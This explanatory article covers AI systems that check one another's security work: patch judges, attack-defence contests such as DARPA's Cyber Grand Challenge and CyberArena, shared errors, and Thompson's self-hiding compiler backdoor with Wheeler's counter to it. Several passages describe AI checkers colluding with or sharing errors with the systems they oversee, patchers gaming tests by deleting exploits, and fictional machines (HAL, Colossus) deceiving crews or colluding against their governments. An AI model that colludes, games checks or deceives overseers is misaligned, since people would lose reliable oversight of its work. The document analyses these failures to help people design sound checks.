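# AI systems that check each other's work in security: contests, shared errors and collusion

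## How one automated system checks another

In computer security, AI systems increasingly test the work of other AI systems. One system tries to break another's repair to a program, judges its report of a flaw or defends against its attack. Most of these systems run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write text, including computer code, a fragment at a time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call one model checking another a default instrument of AI oversight. They give a mostly economic reason: models, unlike human reviewers, are cheap, fast and available in quantity. Anyone relying on such a check needs to know whether the second system catches the first one's mistakes.

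### A patch and its checker

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program meant to remove it. A patch can stop the exploit without removing the flaw. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archive files. The library used to write each file to whatever path the archive specified. An archive containing an entry named "../escape.txt", where the two dots mean "one folder up", could therefore place a file outside the intended folder. In 2016 the library's developers added a check that rejected any entry whose full path did not begin with the path of the target folder.

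That stopped the reported attack. But the check only tested whether a file's path began with the same characters as the target folder's path. If the target was /tmp/x/target, the check also let through files in the neighbouring folder /tmp/x/target_EVIL. The developers fixed this in 2025, more than nine years later, by adding the separator that marks the end of a folder's name to the comparison.

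People wrote both fixes, but suppose an AI system had written the 2016 patch and a second AI system had to decide whether it was safe to ship. The system that wrote the patch is the generator, and the one that examines it is the checker. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of both systems. Here, the ground truth is that the 2016 patch leaves a hole and the 2025 patch closes it. Passing the 2016 patch would be a false acceptance, and rejecting the 2025 patch would be a false alarm.

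False acceptances are easy to find. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) classified AI-written security patches by how they failed and found that 33 of them (10.3%) passed every functional test but remained exploitable. A release process that relied on those tests would have shipped them.

"Safe to ship" also means that the program still does its job, and a checker's mistakes about this can be less obvious. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints and crashed on certain mixtures of types. One plausible patch raises an error whenever either endpoint is not a string. It stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also breaks range(9.9, '0'), a legitimate call that PHP has always allowed. Only a test that the PHP developers added with their own fix reveals the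 problem. Across 112 historical bugs, 90.2% of the patches written with Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known exploit, and 60.7% passed the developers' added tests. Not all of that gap consists of bad patches, because *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests can also reject a valid fix that differs from the developers' own.

A checker may also be too strict. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used a model judge, a language model that gives a verdict on another system's output, on 504 patches that had already passed tests reproducing the original bug. The judge rejected 219. Some of these rejections were clearly mistaken. In five cases, the judge's reasons mentioned compilation errors, although the patches must have compiled to run the tests.

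Counting either kind of error requires ground truth, which is often scarce. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, in which researchers manually inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' reference fix. The researchers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not determine whether the other 51 were correct.

### Three arrangements

Designers pair generators with checkers in three main ways. They set rivals to attack each other, have a checker review a generator's output, or train two systems against each other.

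In a contest, one system gains by exposing a fault in another's work. In the simplest form, each rival receives software to defend and access to its opponents' software. Each system writes exploits against the other side and patches for its own software, so it both produces work and checks its opponents' work. A referee program decides the outcome by running the exploits against the patched software and keeping score. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities fully automatically. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes them writing exploits and defensive patches against their opponents. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, scored each team's patches against the exploits that all the teams had found.

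In a review, the checker receives the patch, the original code and perhaps the exploit, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Google's CodeMender works this way. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, describe a critique tool that compares the code before and after a change to look for unwanted side effects, and a model judge that checks whether a rewritten function still behaves as it did. When the judge reports a failure, the generator revises its work. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the current product also builds the code and tries to exploit a suspected flaw, which filters out false reports. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a similar sequence for its Codex Security tool: validate the issue, propose a patch, add tests, and verify that legitimate behaviour survives. Google Cloud states that developers approve each CodeMender patch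 before it enters the code. The automatic verdict determines which patches a person sees, and the harm from a false acceptance depends on how closely that person checks the patch.

Training two systems against each other changes both models, because training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. It requires a set of tasks and a rule for assigning reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the roles that one such scheme needs: a proposer that answers, a critic that responds to the answer, and a judge whose verdict can serve as the reward. The source of the reward determines what the models learn, so its errors last longer than they would in a review. A judge that wrongly passes the 2016 patch during a review lets one hole through, but if the same verdict is used in training, the generator learns to write more patches like it. Le and colleagues point out this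 danger for any test that superficial patches can pass.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

All three arrangements depend on work being easier to check than to produce. A Sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but moments to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that preparation can widen this gap. Reading somebody's code for errors is tedious, but anyone with a good set of test cases can check a new program quickly. A related formal question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and it remains open. For language models, *The Future of Facts* (2026) attributes the gap to the number of choices involved. A verdict can be a single choice between true and false, whereas an answer is a long sequence of choices, each of which adds to the difficulty.

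*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solution. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were right, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

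In security the imbalance is sharpest for exploits, since finding one may take long study of a program but running it takes only a command. Researchers therefore ask for a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it exists. In the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, running such a proof either triggers the flaw, shows that the program blocks the attack, or is inconclusive because something else broke, such as the build or the test equipment. The inconclusive category matters because, without it, a program that no longer starts could be counted as blocking every exploit.

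The imbalance reverses when the question is whether any flaw remains. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) observes that code may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it contains no vulnerability can require exhaustive formal verification or a full security audit. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. He mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not prove the password safe, and no number of further years without incident would refute someone who insists that an attacker will eventually guess it.

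A checker can still gather evidence, commonly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. *PatchBench* (2026) uses a fuzzer to generate many variants of the original exploit, and accepts a patch only if none of the variants that crash the unpatched program still triggers an error. This is a much harder test than replaying one exploit, but its value depends on which kinds of attack the variants cover. The 2016 patch to plexus-utils blocks every entry that leads straight up out of the target folder, by any number of levels. A checker could have tested a million such entries and seen them all blocked without learning whether an entry could reach the neighbouring folder.

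Formal proof does not remove the problem either, because a proof covers only a stated property under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Someone could have proved that the 2016 patch admits only files whose paths begin with the target's path, and the hole would still have been there.

If a checker finds a working exploit, this proves that the patch fails, and anyone can confirm it by running the exploit. Finding no exploit is weaker evidence that the patch works, because its strength depends on how good the search was.

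### What an adversary adds to a second opinion

The simplest check is to have a model read the patch and say whether it looks right. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this kind of review on 30 documents and pieces of code containing 150 deliberately planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, together caught 42.7% of the errors.

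Reviewers miss errors partly because they tend to start from the author's account of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls this frame inheritance. When critics wrongly endorsed an answer, 85–100% of their reviews had adopted the proposer's framing and checked the answer against it. When their verdict was right, 95–100% of the reviews had worked through the problem from scratch. In the plexus-utils case, the inherited frame would be "entries must not climb above the folder", which the 2016 patch fully satisfies.

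Under an adversarial incentive, a checker's score rises only when it exposes a fault. Agreeing with the author does not raise its score, so it makes sense for the checker to search where the author did not. It also has to produce a case in which the patch fails, which is more useful than an opinion.

In the system Iranmanesh and colleagues built for this task, one agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code, produces an exploit that proves a vulnerability exists. A second agent patches the program until the exploit no longer works. The attacking agent then receives the patched program and looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability, and each one it finds joins the list that the next patch must block. An ordinary program runs every exploit and records what happens, so neither agent judges its own success. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch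 that had already blocked the original exploit. Some of those bypasses may be close variants of one another, so the researchers treat 41% as an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct one. Both agents used the same model in these runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a good part of the benefit came from the change of task and from running the code, rather than from a difference in ability.

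This is evidence about an adversarial assignment more than about an incentive, since the attacking agent was following an instruction, not competing for points. The same is largely true of an economics example in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), where one model proposed theoretical results and another company's model was instructed to refute them. The second model caught three false claims that a confident single pass would have presented as theorems. A neutral second reader might have caught some of them too, but the example didn't include one for comparison.

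A checker that is rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to invent them. An attacker with access to the code could weaken the program and then report the weakness, and a patching system could pass its test by deleting the exploit. Contests therefore need a referee that gives credit only for what a system demonstrates. Iranmanesh and colleagues provide this by undoing any change the attacker makes to the program and any change the patcher makes to the stored exploits, and by giving neither side credit for an inconclusive run.

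Even with a sound referee, a second system may add no safety. The checker may share the generator's errors, so that both accept the same bad patch. Gorbett and colleagues stress that this agreement looks exactly like agreement on a good patch. The two systems may also collude, which means they act together, by agreement or tacitly, against the interest of whoever relies on the check.

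## Earlier forms in security practice and in fiction

Collusion and shared errors are not new dangers. Banks and armies have long had to guard against two insiders working together, and the engineers who built the first computers had to worry about parts failing at the same time.

### Two people for one act

Under dual control, a sensitive act takes two people. A vault opens only when two employees each enter their own half of the combination, and a missile crew can launch only if two officers turn their keys together. Separation of duties assigns the steps of a task to different people. One clerk enters a payment and another releases it, so neither can invent a supplier and pay it alone.

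If one employee in a hundred would steal given the chance, and one person's dishonesty is independent of another's, then both members of a randomly chosen pair will be dishonest once in ten thousand cases. But a thief looks for a willing partner, or works beside the same colleague for years until that colleague agrees to help, which is why banks rotate staff and require them to take holidays. A second clerk who approves everything without reading it can do as much damage as an accomplice.

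### Voting among unreliable parts

Dual control mainly defends against dishonesty. To guard against malfunction, a designer can run several components and take the majority answer. John von Neumann explored the limits of this idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), which was based on lectures he gave at Caltech in 1952.

If three components each answer yes or no, and each is wrong with probability p independently of the others, their majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, which adds up to 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1, the result is 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting helps only if p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5 it gains nothing, and at p = 0.6 the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time.

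This calculation also assumes a perfect vote counter. If the counter itself reverses the result one time in ten, the output is wrong 12.2% of the time, which is worse than the 10% error rate of a single component. Von Neumann could not assume a perfect counter, because he had to build it from the same unreliable parts. He therefore carried each signal on a bundle of lines and read its value from whether nearly all or very few of them were on. Gacs (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, describes the key element as a restoring unit, which suppresses the minority within a bundle before scattered errors can build up. This increases the size of the circuit moderately, from N perfect components to on the order of N log N unreliable ones. None of this helps if the components fail together, because three components that always err on the same cases are still wrong 10% of the time.

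The same reasoning appeared in fiction in 1956. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that three clairvoyants foresee, and a radio announcer explains why there are three. To check a computer, he says, engineers feed the data to a second computer of identical design. If the two disagree, nobody can tell which is right, so a third one decides. He adds that two computers are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. That is true when the error comes from a random hardware fault, but identical machines would all reproduce a mistake in their design.

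Dick's plot depends on another weakness. The police commissioner, Anderton, finds his own name on a card as the future murderer of a retired general, Kaplan. Two of the clairvoyants predict the murder and one predicts that it will not happen, so the system reports a majority for murder. Anderton plays back all three recordings and finds that the reports were made one after another, each incorporating the one before. In the first, he learns that Kaplan is plotting against the police and kills him. In the second, he also knows about the first report and decides not to kill Kaplan. In the third, he also knows about the second report, sees that Kaplan can use it to discredit the police, and decides to kill him after all.

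The first and third reports therefore agree on the killing but describe different situations, and Anderton calls the majority an illusion. The machinery had counted verdicts and ignored the reasons for them. The third report turns out to be correct because it came last, not because another report agreed with it. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the 2002 film *Minority Report*, all three reports become minority reports in Dick's version, and the film drops this as too complex.

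Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has only two machines. HAL 9000, the computer aboard a spaceship, predicts that a communications unit will soon fail. The astronauts bring the unit inside and find nothing wrong with it. Mission control then reports that an identical computer on Earth contradicts the prediction, and HAL blames human error. This is the deadlock that Dick's announcer describes, but here the astronauts can find out which computer is right by putting the unit back and seeing whether it fails. HAL kills the astronaut who goes out to put it back.

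Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* traces HAL's breakdown to its orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL's twin on Earth had no crew to deceive, so it would not have been under that strain. An exact copy can expose an error that comes from one machine's circumstances, but if the error had been in the design of the 9000 series, the twin would presumably have made it too and confirmed HAL's result.

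### Breaking in as a test

In the 1970s, organisations began to test the security of entire computer systems by having teams try to break in. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), by two US Air Force officers, describes work of this kind done from March 1972 to June 1973. The Air Force was considering Multics, an operating system that many users shared, for a data centre that would hold both Secret and Top Secret material. Karger and Schell described the system's security controls, then carried out a penetration exercise on the machine that ran it and a preliminary one on that machine's successor.

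They found significant vulnerabilities in Multics, although it was more secure than other systems of its time. According to Multicians, a website about the system's history, one exploit led Mike Schroeder and Jerry Saltzer to propose a hardware change, so that the new machine automatically checked arguments, the values that one program hands to another. The website also says that nobody discovered a back door in Multics on the new machine. That is encouraging, but it is the same kind of evidence as Herley's fifteen years of using a weak password without apparent trouble.

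In Core War, a programming game that dates from 1984, both sides attack and defend, whereas with Multics only the Air Force team attacked. Players write short programs called warriors, and a simulator places them at random in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. It then executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Because the memory does not distinguish code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions. If it places a data cell where the opponent is about to execute an instruction, the opponent's process stops, and the last warrior running wins.

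Some Core War warriors also check their own code. An early one called Scanner kept two copies of itself. The running copy compared itself with the spare and repaired any difference, always assuming that the running copy was correct, so damage to it could spread to the spare. Scanner's programmer went on to work on a version with three copies, for the reason Dick's announcer gives, that when only two disagree, there is no way to tell which is correct.

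In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the warriors. The model altered a warrior's code, the simulator scored the result, and the model then altered the best programs again. In the simplest version, each warrior evolved to beat one fixed opponent. Collectively, the resulting warriors beat or tied 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28%. Each had adapted to the opponent it trained against. In the full version, every new warrior faced all the previous winners, and over many rounds the warriors did better against human-written programs they had not trained against.

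This is a reason for anyone who wants to test software by attacking it to keep old attacks and go on adding new ones. But Kumar and colleagues also found that warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike. If attackers that develop separately converge on the same strategy, using several of them may add less variety than one would expect from their number.

Core War gives a clear result because the competing programs, called warriors, can overwrite each other but cannot alter the simulator. The Cyber Grand Challenge later needed a referee with the same protection. Outside a game, the tools that people use to inspect a program may themselves be compromised.

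### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

People write and read programs as source code, which a compiler translates into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs. An attacker who alters only the executable leaves no trace in the source code, but recompiling the program removes the alteration. Karger and Schell saw that an attacker could get around this by putting a trap door (a hidden way in) in the compiler, which could then restore trap doors elsewhere in the system even if somebody recompiled all of it. The Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, so its trap door could also restore itself. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protection far more important than any individual flaw they had found.

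Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, read about the possibility in an Air Force document whose title he could not recall. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains how he built such a compiler, starting with a harmless example. Suppose the C compiler, which is itself written in C, does not yet recognise "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab. A programmer adds a line to its source code giving the tab's numerical code, 11, then compiles and installs the new version. The programmer can then replace 11 with "\v" in the source code, because the installed compiler translates "\v" into 11. Every later compiler built from that source code makes the same translation, although the number no longer appears there.

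A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and miscompiles it, so that login accepts a password he knows as well as the user's own.
2. He adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces into the new executable.
3. He compiles this source with the clean compiler and installs the result as the official one.
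4. He deletes both pieces from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler that the installed one produces still contains the backdoor. A reviewer could read every line of source, make no mistake and still pass a compromised system. In a common self-test, a compiler compiles its own source, the resulting compiler compiles that source again, and the developers compare the two executables. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a corrupt compiler can pass this test because it copies its corruption exactly each time.

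Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's version. Wheeler writes that Thompson subverted another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected the attack. thaliaarchi's notes, *Trusting Trust*, relay a story from an online forum, which is weak evidence, in which a bug made the executable grow by one byte each time it compiled itself and someone in another department noticed. If the story is true, the executable's growth exposed the backdoor, but reading the source code would still have revealed nothing.

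Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, develops an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. It brings in a second compiler of different origin. In a common case, the suspect compiler, A, is supposed to be the result of compiling its published source code, S, with an earlier build of that same source. Let T be the second compiler. The test then runs as follows:

1. Compile S with T. Call the resulting compiler B.
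2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B's machine code will be quite different from A's because T translates source code differently, but B should still behave as S prescribes. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. A compiler's output is itself an executable, so B and an honest build of S should produce identical executables when they compile the same source code. A is supposed to be what an honest build of S produces when it compiles S, so C should match A exactly. If A contains a backdoor that is absent from S, C will lack it and the comparison will fail.

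The test is practical because it relies on an exact match. Any computer can compare two files, but no general method can decide whether two different executables always do the same thing. The compiler must therefore be deterministic, producing the same output whenever it gets the same input. Wheeler recommends first repeating the process that supposedly produced A, as a control. He found that this often failed, for instance because organisations had not recorded everything they needed to rebuild their own compiler. He proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions, and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

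The crucial assumption is that T is "trusted", by which Wheeler means only that there is good reason to believe it contains no hidden code that would affect this particular test. T may be slow, have bugs, or even be malicious towards other programs. The test environment and the program that compares the files must meet the same condition. Wheeler therefore assumes that nobody has planted a matching backdoor on both sides.

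This is weaker than requiring the two compilers to make unrelated mistakes. That requirement would be hard to defend after John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler argues that a self-reproducing backdoor takes clever, deliberate programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. The test therefore protects well against sabotage but much less against shared error. Wheeler concedes that it would miss an ordinary bug that made both compilers mistranslate S in the same way.

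Defenders also have the advantage of moving second. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* notes that they can choose compiler T after the attack, or write it themselves, so an attacker cannot know in advance which compilers to corrupt. Wheeler also explains that a pass shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code. In 2016, users found that when a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio compiled a program, it quietly added calls that could report on the program's use. Diverse double-compiling would not typically catch such additions.

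### Rivals that may stop being rivals

A defender can choose an independent compiler, but when the checker is another institution, its independence usually depends on a conflict of interest. Dick's story also includes such a check. When a new colleague wonders whether suspects ever try to bribe the police, Anderton says it would do them no good because the Army gets a duplicate of every card. After his own name comes up, he pockets the card, knowing that the Army will have the other copy.

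The duplicate makes it hard to hide a prediction, and the Army, as a rival of the police, can be relied on to check it for faults. But a rival wants to win, so the Army isn't impartial. Kaplan and his fellow officers lost their power over domestic policing after a war and want it back. With the help of an informer inside the police, Kaplan obtains the clairvoyants' reports and sets out to use them to bring down the whole system.

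D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) has the opposite problem. The American government hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and discovers that the Soviet Union has built a counterpart called Guardian. The two computers, each meant to deter the other side, ask for a communication line, exchange mathematics until the scientists can no longer follow, and begin to act together. Their designers had assumed that the machines would be enemies, as the governments were. When the governments cut the line, the computers launch missiles to force them to restore it.

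Each of these checks depends on a condition, and some conditions are easier for a designer to guarantee than others. Voting needs components that fail independently, and engineers can at least look for common causes of failure. Wheeler's test needs a second compiler without the same backdoor, which a determined defender could write from scratch. Core War needs a referee that the players cannot alter, which whoever runs the game can provide. Dual control, the Army's duplicate cards and the two defence computers all need parties that remain unwilling to collude against the people relying on them. This is the hardest condition to guarantee, because the parties can agree to collude long after the designer has finished.

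## Contests in which AI systems attack and defend against each other

Core War confines its programs to a small simulated memory. Since the mid-1990s, hackers have held similar contests on working computer networks, under the name "capture the flag". Schneier (2022), in *Robot Hacking Games*, describes teams that defend their own computers while attacking everyone else's. A typical contest runs like this:

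1. The organisers give every team an identical copy of a program that provides a service over a network, such as flight booking. The program contains vulnerabilities, and each copy holds a flag, a secret piece of text that ordinary users cannot read.
2. Each team searches its own copy for vulnerabilities.
3. When a team finds one, it writes an exploit and runs it against the other teams' copies. A stolen flag proves that the exploit worked.
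4. The team also patches its own copy, before a rival finds the same vulnerability and steals its flag.
5. Throughout the contest, the organisers send ordinary requests to every copy and deduct points if a copy stops answering them properly.

All teams start with the same flaws, so a team that finds one learns what to repair and how to break into the systems of teams that have not repaired it.

Step 5 includes ordinary requests because a team could otherwise protect its flag perfectly by switching the program off. In *House Rules*, their account of designing the scoring for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) point out that a program that does nothing has perfect security and is very easy to supply. The availability score removes that option by giving points for keeping the service running. It also penalises patches like the one that stopped PHP's range() function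 from crashing but made it reject legitimate calls.

The weight given to availability can decide who wins a contest. If only availability counted, a defender that never changed the program would do best. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders over 134 staged attacks, counting both the harm from the attack and the burden imposed by the defender's own actions. The defender that kept the harm lowest also imposed the highest burden, and a variant that imposed less beat it overall.

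### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven cyber reasoning systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes at the Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They played 96 rounds, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event. DARPA (2016) announced that the top scorer was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure.

The systems sent their exploits and patches to the organisers, who ran them on their own machines, so the systems never attacked each other directly. An exploit could succeed by crashing the rival's program with particular values, agreed beforehand, in two of the processor's registers, which showed that the attacker could control what the program did next. It could also succeed by extracting four consecutive bytes from a region of memory that held fresh random data every time the program started. A computer can check either result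 without human judgement.

For each program in each round, a system's score was:

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. The organisers measured how many of their automatically generated tests the patched program still passed, and how much slower or larger it had become, and used the worse of the two results. They ignored slowdowns of up to 5%. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation rewarded attacks and was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system's exploit worked against. Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms so that no system could win by excelling at only one of them. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll adds that the organisers then multiplied the result by 100, so a system could earn at most 400 for one program in one round.

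Suppose a system patches a program and the patch slows it, reducing the program's availability to 0.9. No rival breaks in, and the system's own exploit works against two of its six rivals. The system scores 0.9 × 2 × (1 + 2/6) × 100 = 240. If it had left the program unpatched and a rival had broken in, it would have scored 1 × 1 × 1.33 × 100 = 133. The patch therefore gains the system 107 points a round.

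However, installing the patch took the program out of service for one round, and its availability for that round was 0. The organisers applied this rule whenever an owner replaced a program, because they wanted to imitate real companies, which can rarely tolerate downtime. In the example, the system loses 133 points during that round and has regained them by the end of the second round with the patch in place.

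Patching lowers a system's score if no rival has a working exploit. The unpatched program scores 1 × 2 × 1.33 × 100 = 267 points a round. The system loses all 267 points in the round when it installs the patch, and 27 points in every later round because the patch slows the program down. Under these rules, a system could do better by leaving a known vulnerability unpatched until a rival attacked it.

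The third-placed team, Shellphish, may have lost points by patching more often than the scoring rewarded. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) write that their system carried out more successful exploits than any other and that rivals exploited it on the fewest programs. They blame their game strategy for the lost points. In one round that survives in the archive, Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* shows that Shellphish replaced four programs, while no other team replaced more than two and Mayhem's team replaced none. A single round cannot explain the final result, but this one is consistent with Shellphish having patched too often.

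The organisers had judged security more strictly in the qualifying event, where they tested every patch with exploits written by the program's authors as well as those of the other entrants, and gave zero to any system that returned the original program unchanged. For the final they dropped the authors' exploits, because they expected them to stop working once the systems had begun to patch. The security score then depended entirely on the rivals' attacks. Price and colleagues work through a match in which Team A repairs its program perfectly but never attacks, and Team B does nothing. Both score 200. Because nobody attacks either program, the rules give the vulnerable one the same security mark as the repaired one, which is a false acceptance.

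The exploits written by each program's author had also protected the qualifying event against collusion. Anybody could enter online, and the organisers worried that one team might register many fake teams whose exploits it already knew how to block. They therefore gave a patch security points only if it blocked at least one of the author's exploits, which a team could not supply itself.

### What a rival could learn from a patch

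While a patched program was out of service for a round, every rival could download and study it. The organisers allowed this to discourage patches that worked only if attackers did not understand them. For instance, a rival that examined the 2016 fix to plexus-utils might have noticed that it checked only the first characters of a path.

Systems also received the results of their own exploits, every competitor's score for the round, and most of the network traffic to their own programs. That traffic included rivals' exploits, so a system could copy an attack and use it against the rival that sent it. Using an exploit therefore risked giving it away, and installing a patch let rivals compare the old and new programs to see what had changed.

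In practice, the systems made little use of each other's patches. The rules let teams add code that hindered analysis, and Team Shellphish found it easy to make an analysis tool crash or become very slow. The team did not dare to run its heavier tools on rivals' patched programs, and knew of no team that did. Its system searched the original program for vulnerabilities and gave the patched versions only a quick pass, enough to adjust an existing exploit if the patch had only moved things around in memory. The patches that survived the final had therefore survived mainly attacks designed for the unpatched program. Their survival is weaker evidence than the contest format might suggest, and much weaker than what Iranmanesh and colleagues got by having an agent attack each new patch afresh.

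Price and colleagues report that one team wrote exploits that took control of a rival's program and then sent it into an endless loop, probably because elapsed time counted towards the availability score. Speed was difficult to measure even without interference. Team Shellphish say that the organisers' figures for identical, unpatched programs varied significantly from team to team.

### CyberArena

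The systems of 2016 relied on program-analysis techniques such as fuzzing. Ten years later, language models do this work, and they have become too capable for many of the fixed tests. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (December 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They add that such tests are more expensive and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

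CyberArena, which researchers from 2077AI, the University of California and other institutions released in October 2026, uses other AI systems as the defenders. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes it in detail in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026). The researchers entered twelve combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives the model its instructions and tools) and collected 466 valid matches.

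In each match, two systems attack and defend at the same time over three 20-minute rounds. The platform plants new flags at the start of each round, and flags stolen earlier lose their value. Patches stay in place, so an attacker cannot win a whole match with one script if the opponent repairs the hole it uses. Defenders may rewrite the service's code and restart it. The platform uses a separate container, an isolated environment that the competitors do not control, to check that the service is running and still does its particular job. A system's score gives equal weight to the rounds in which it captured the opponent's flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and the availability of its service.

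OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an expected score of 78.6, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 68.5. The other models scored between 56.3 and 67.1. Cost did not follow rank closely, with a match costing an average of $17.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $30.60 for Claude Opus 5 and $4.70 for GLM-5.3.

To compare contests with solitary testing, the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all 40 tasks with no defender and two attempts at each. All three models solved the same 30. When those 30 tasks came up in matches, their capture rates in the third round were 52%, 37% and 35%, respectively.

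Live defence probably accounts for much of that fall, since by the third round the opponent has had 40 minutes to make repairs. But the models also had more work than before, because each had to patch its own service and keep it running while it attacked, all under a time limit. Separating the two effects would require matches in which an attacker with no service of its own faced a live defender.

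Speed mattered a great deal. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol typically installed its first patch after 2.3 minutes, while the medians for the other systems ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match against Claude Opus 4.8, it stole the flag after 0.7 minutes, patched its own service at 1.2 minutes, ran its own exploit to check the patch, and then repaired a similar flaw nearby. Claude Opus 4.8 independently found the same vulnerability and two variants of it, but it combined the three repairs in one patch, which it installed at 18.9 minutes, long after losing its flag. The match rewarded the quicker patch, though outside a contest a release manager might well prefer the more thorough one.

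### How CyberArena rated the systems and vetted its tasks

Twelve entrants can be paired in 66 ways, which across 40 tasks gives 2,640 combinations, far too many to play repeatedly, so the researchers estimated each system's abilities from a sample of matches. Their model gives each system three unobserved abilities, for attack, defence and availability, and adjusts for the task's difficulty, the kind of vulnerability, the round, and the previous round's events. Capturing a flag on a hard task from a strong defender thus counts for more than capturing one on an easy task from a weak defender.

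The first 48 matches gave rough estimates of the systems' abilities. After each later batch, the researchers recalculated all the estimates and chose the next pairings based on how much information their results would add. They used a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of abilities and represents the remaining uncertainty as a bell curve around it. By the 22nd batch the expected scores were barely changing, even though Claude Opus 5 had joined only at the 18th.

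As a check, the researchers fitted the much simpler Bradley–Terry model, which uses only who beat whom. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.85, so the two methods put about 61 of the 66 pairs in the same order. The methods ranked different systems first. Claude Opus 5 had won slightly more of its matches than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in their eight direct meetings it won three, lost two and drew three. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the safest reading is that these two systems were clearly ahead of the other ten but it is unclear which was better.

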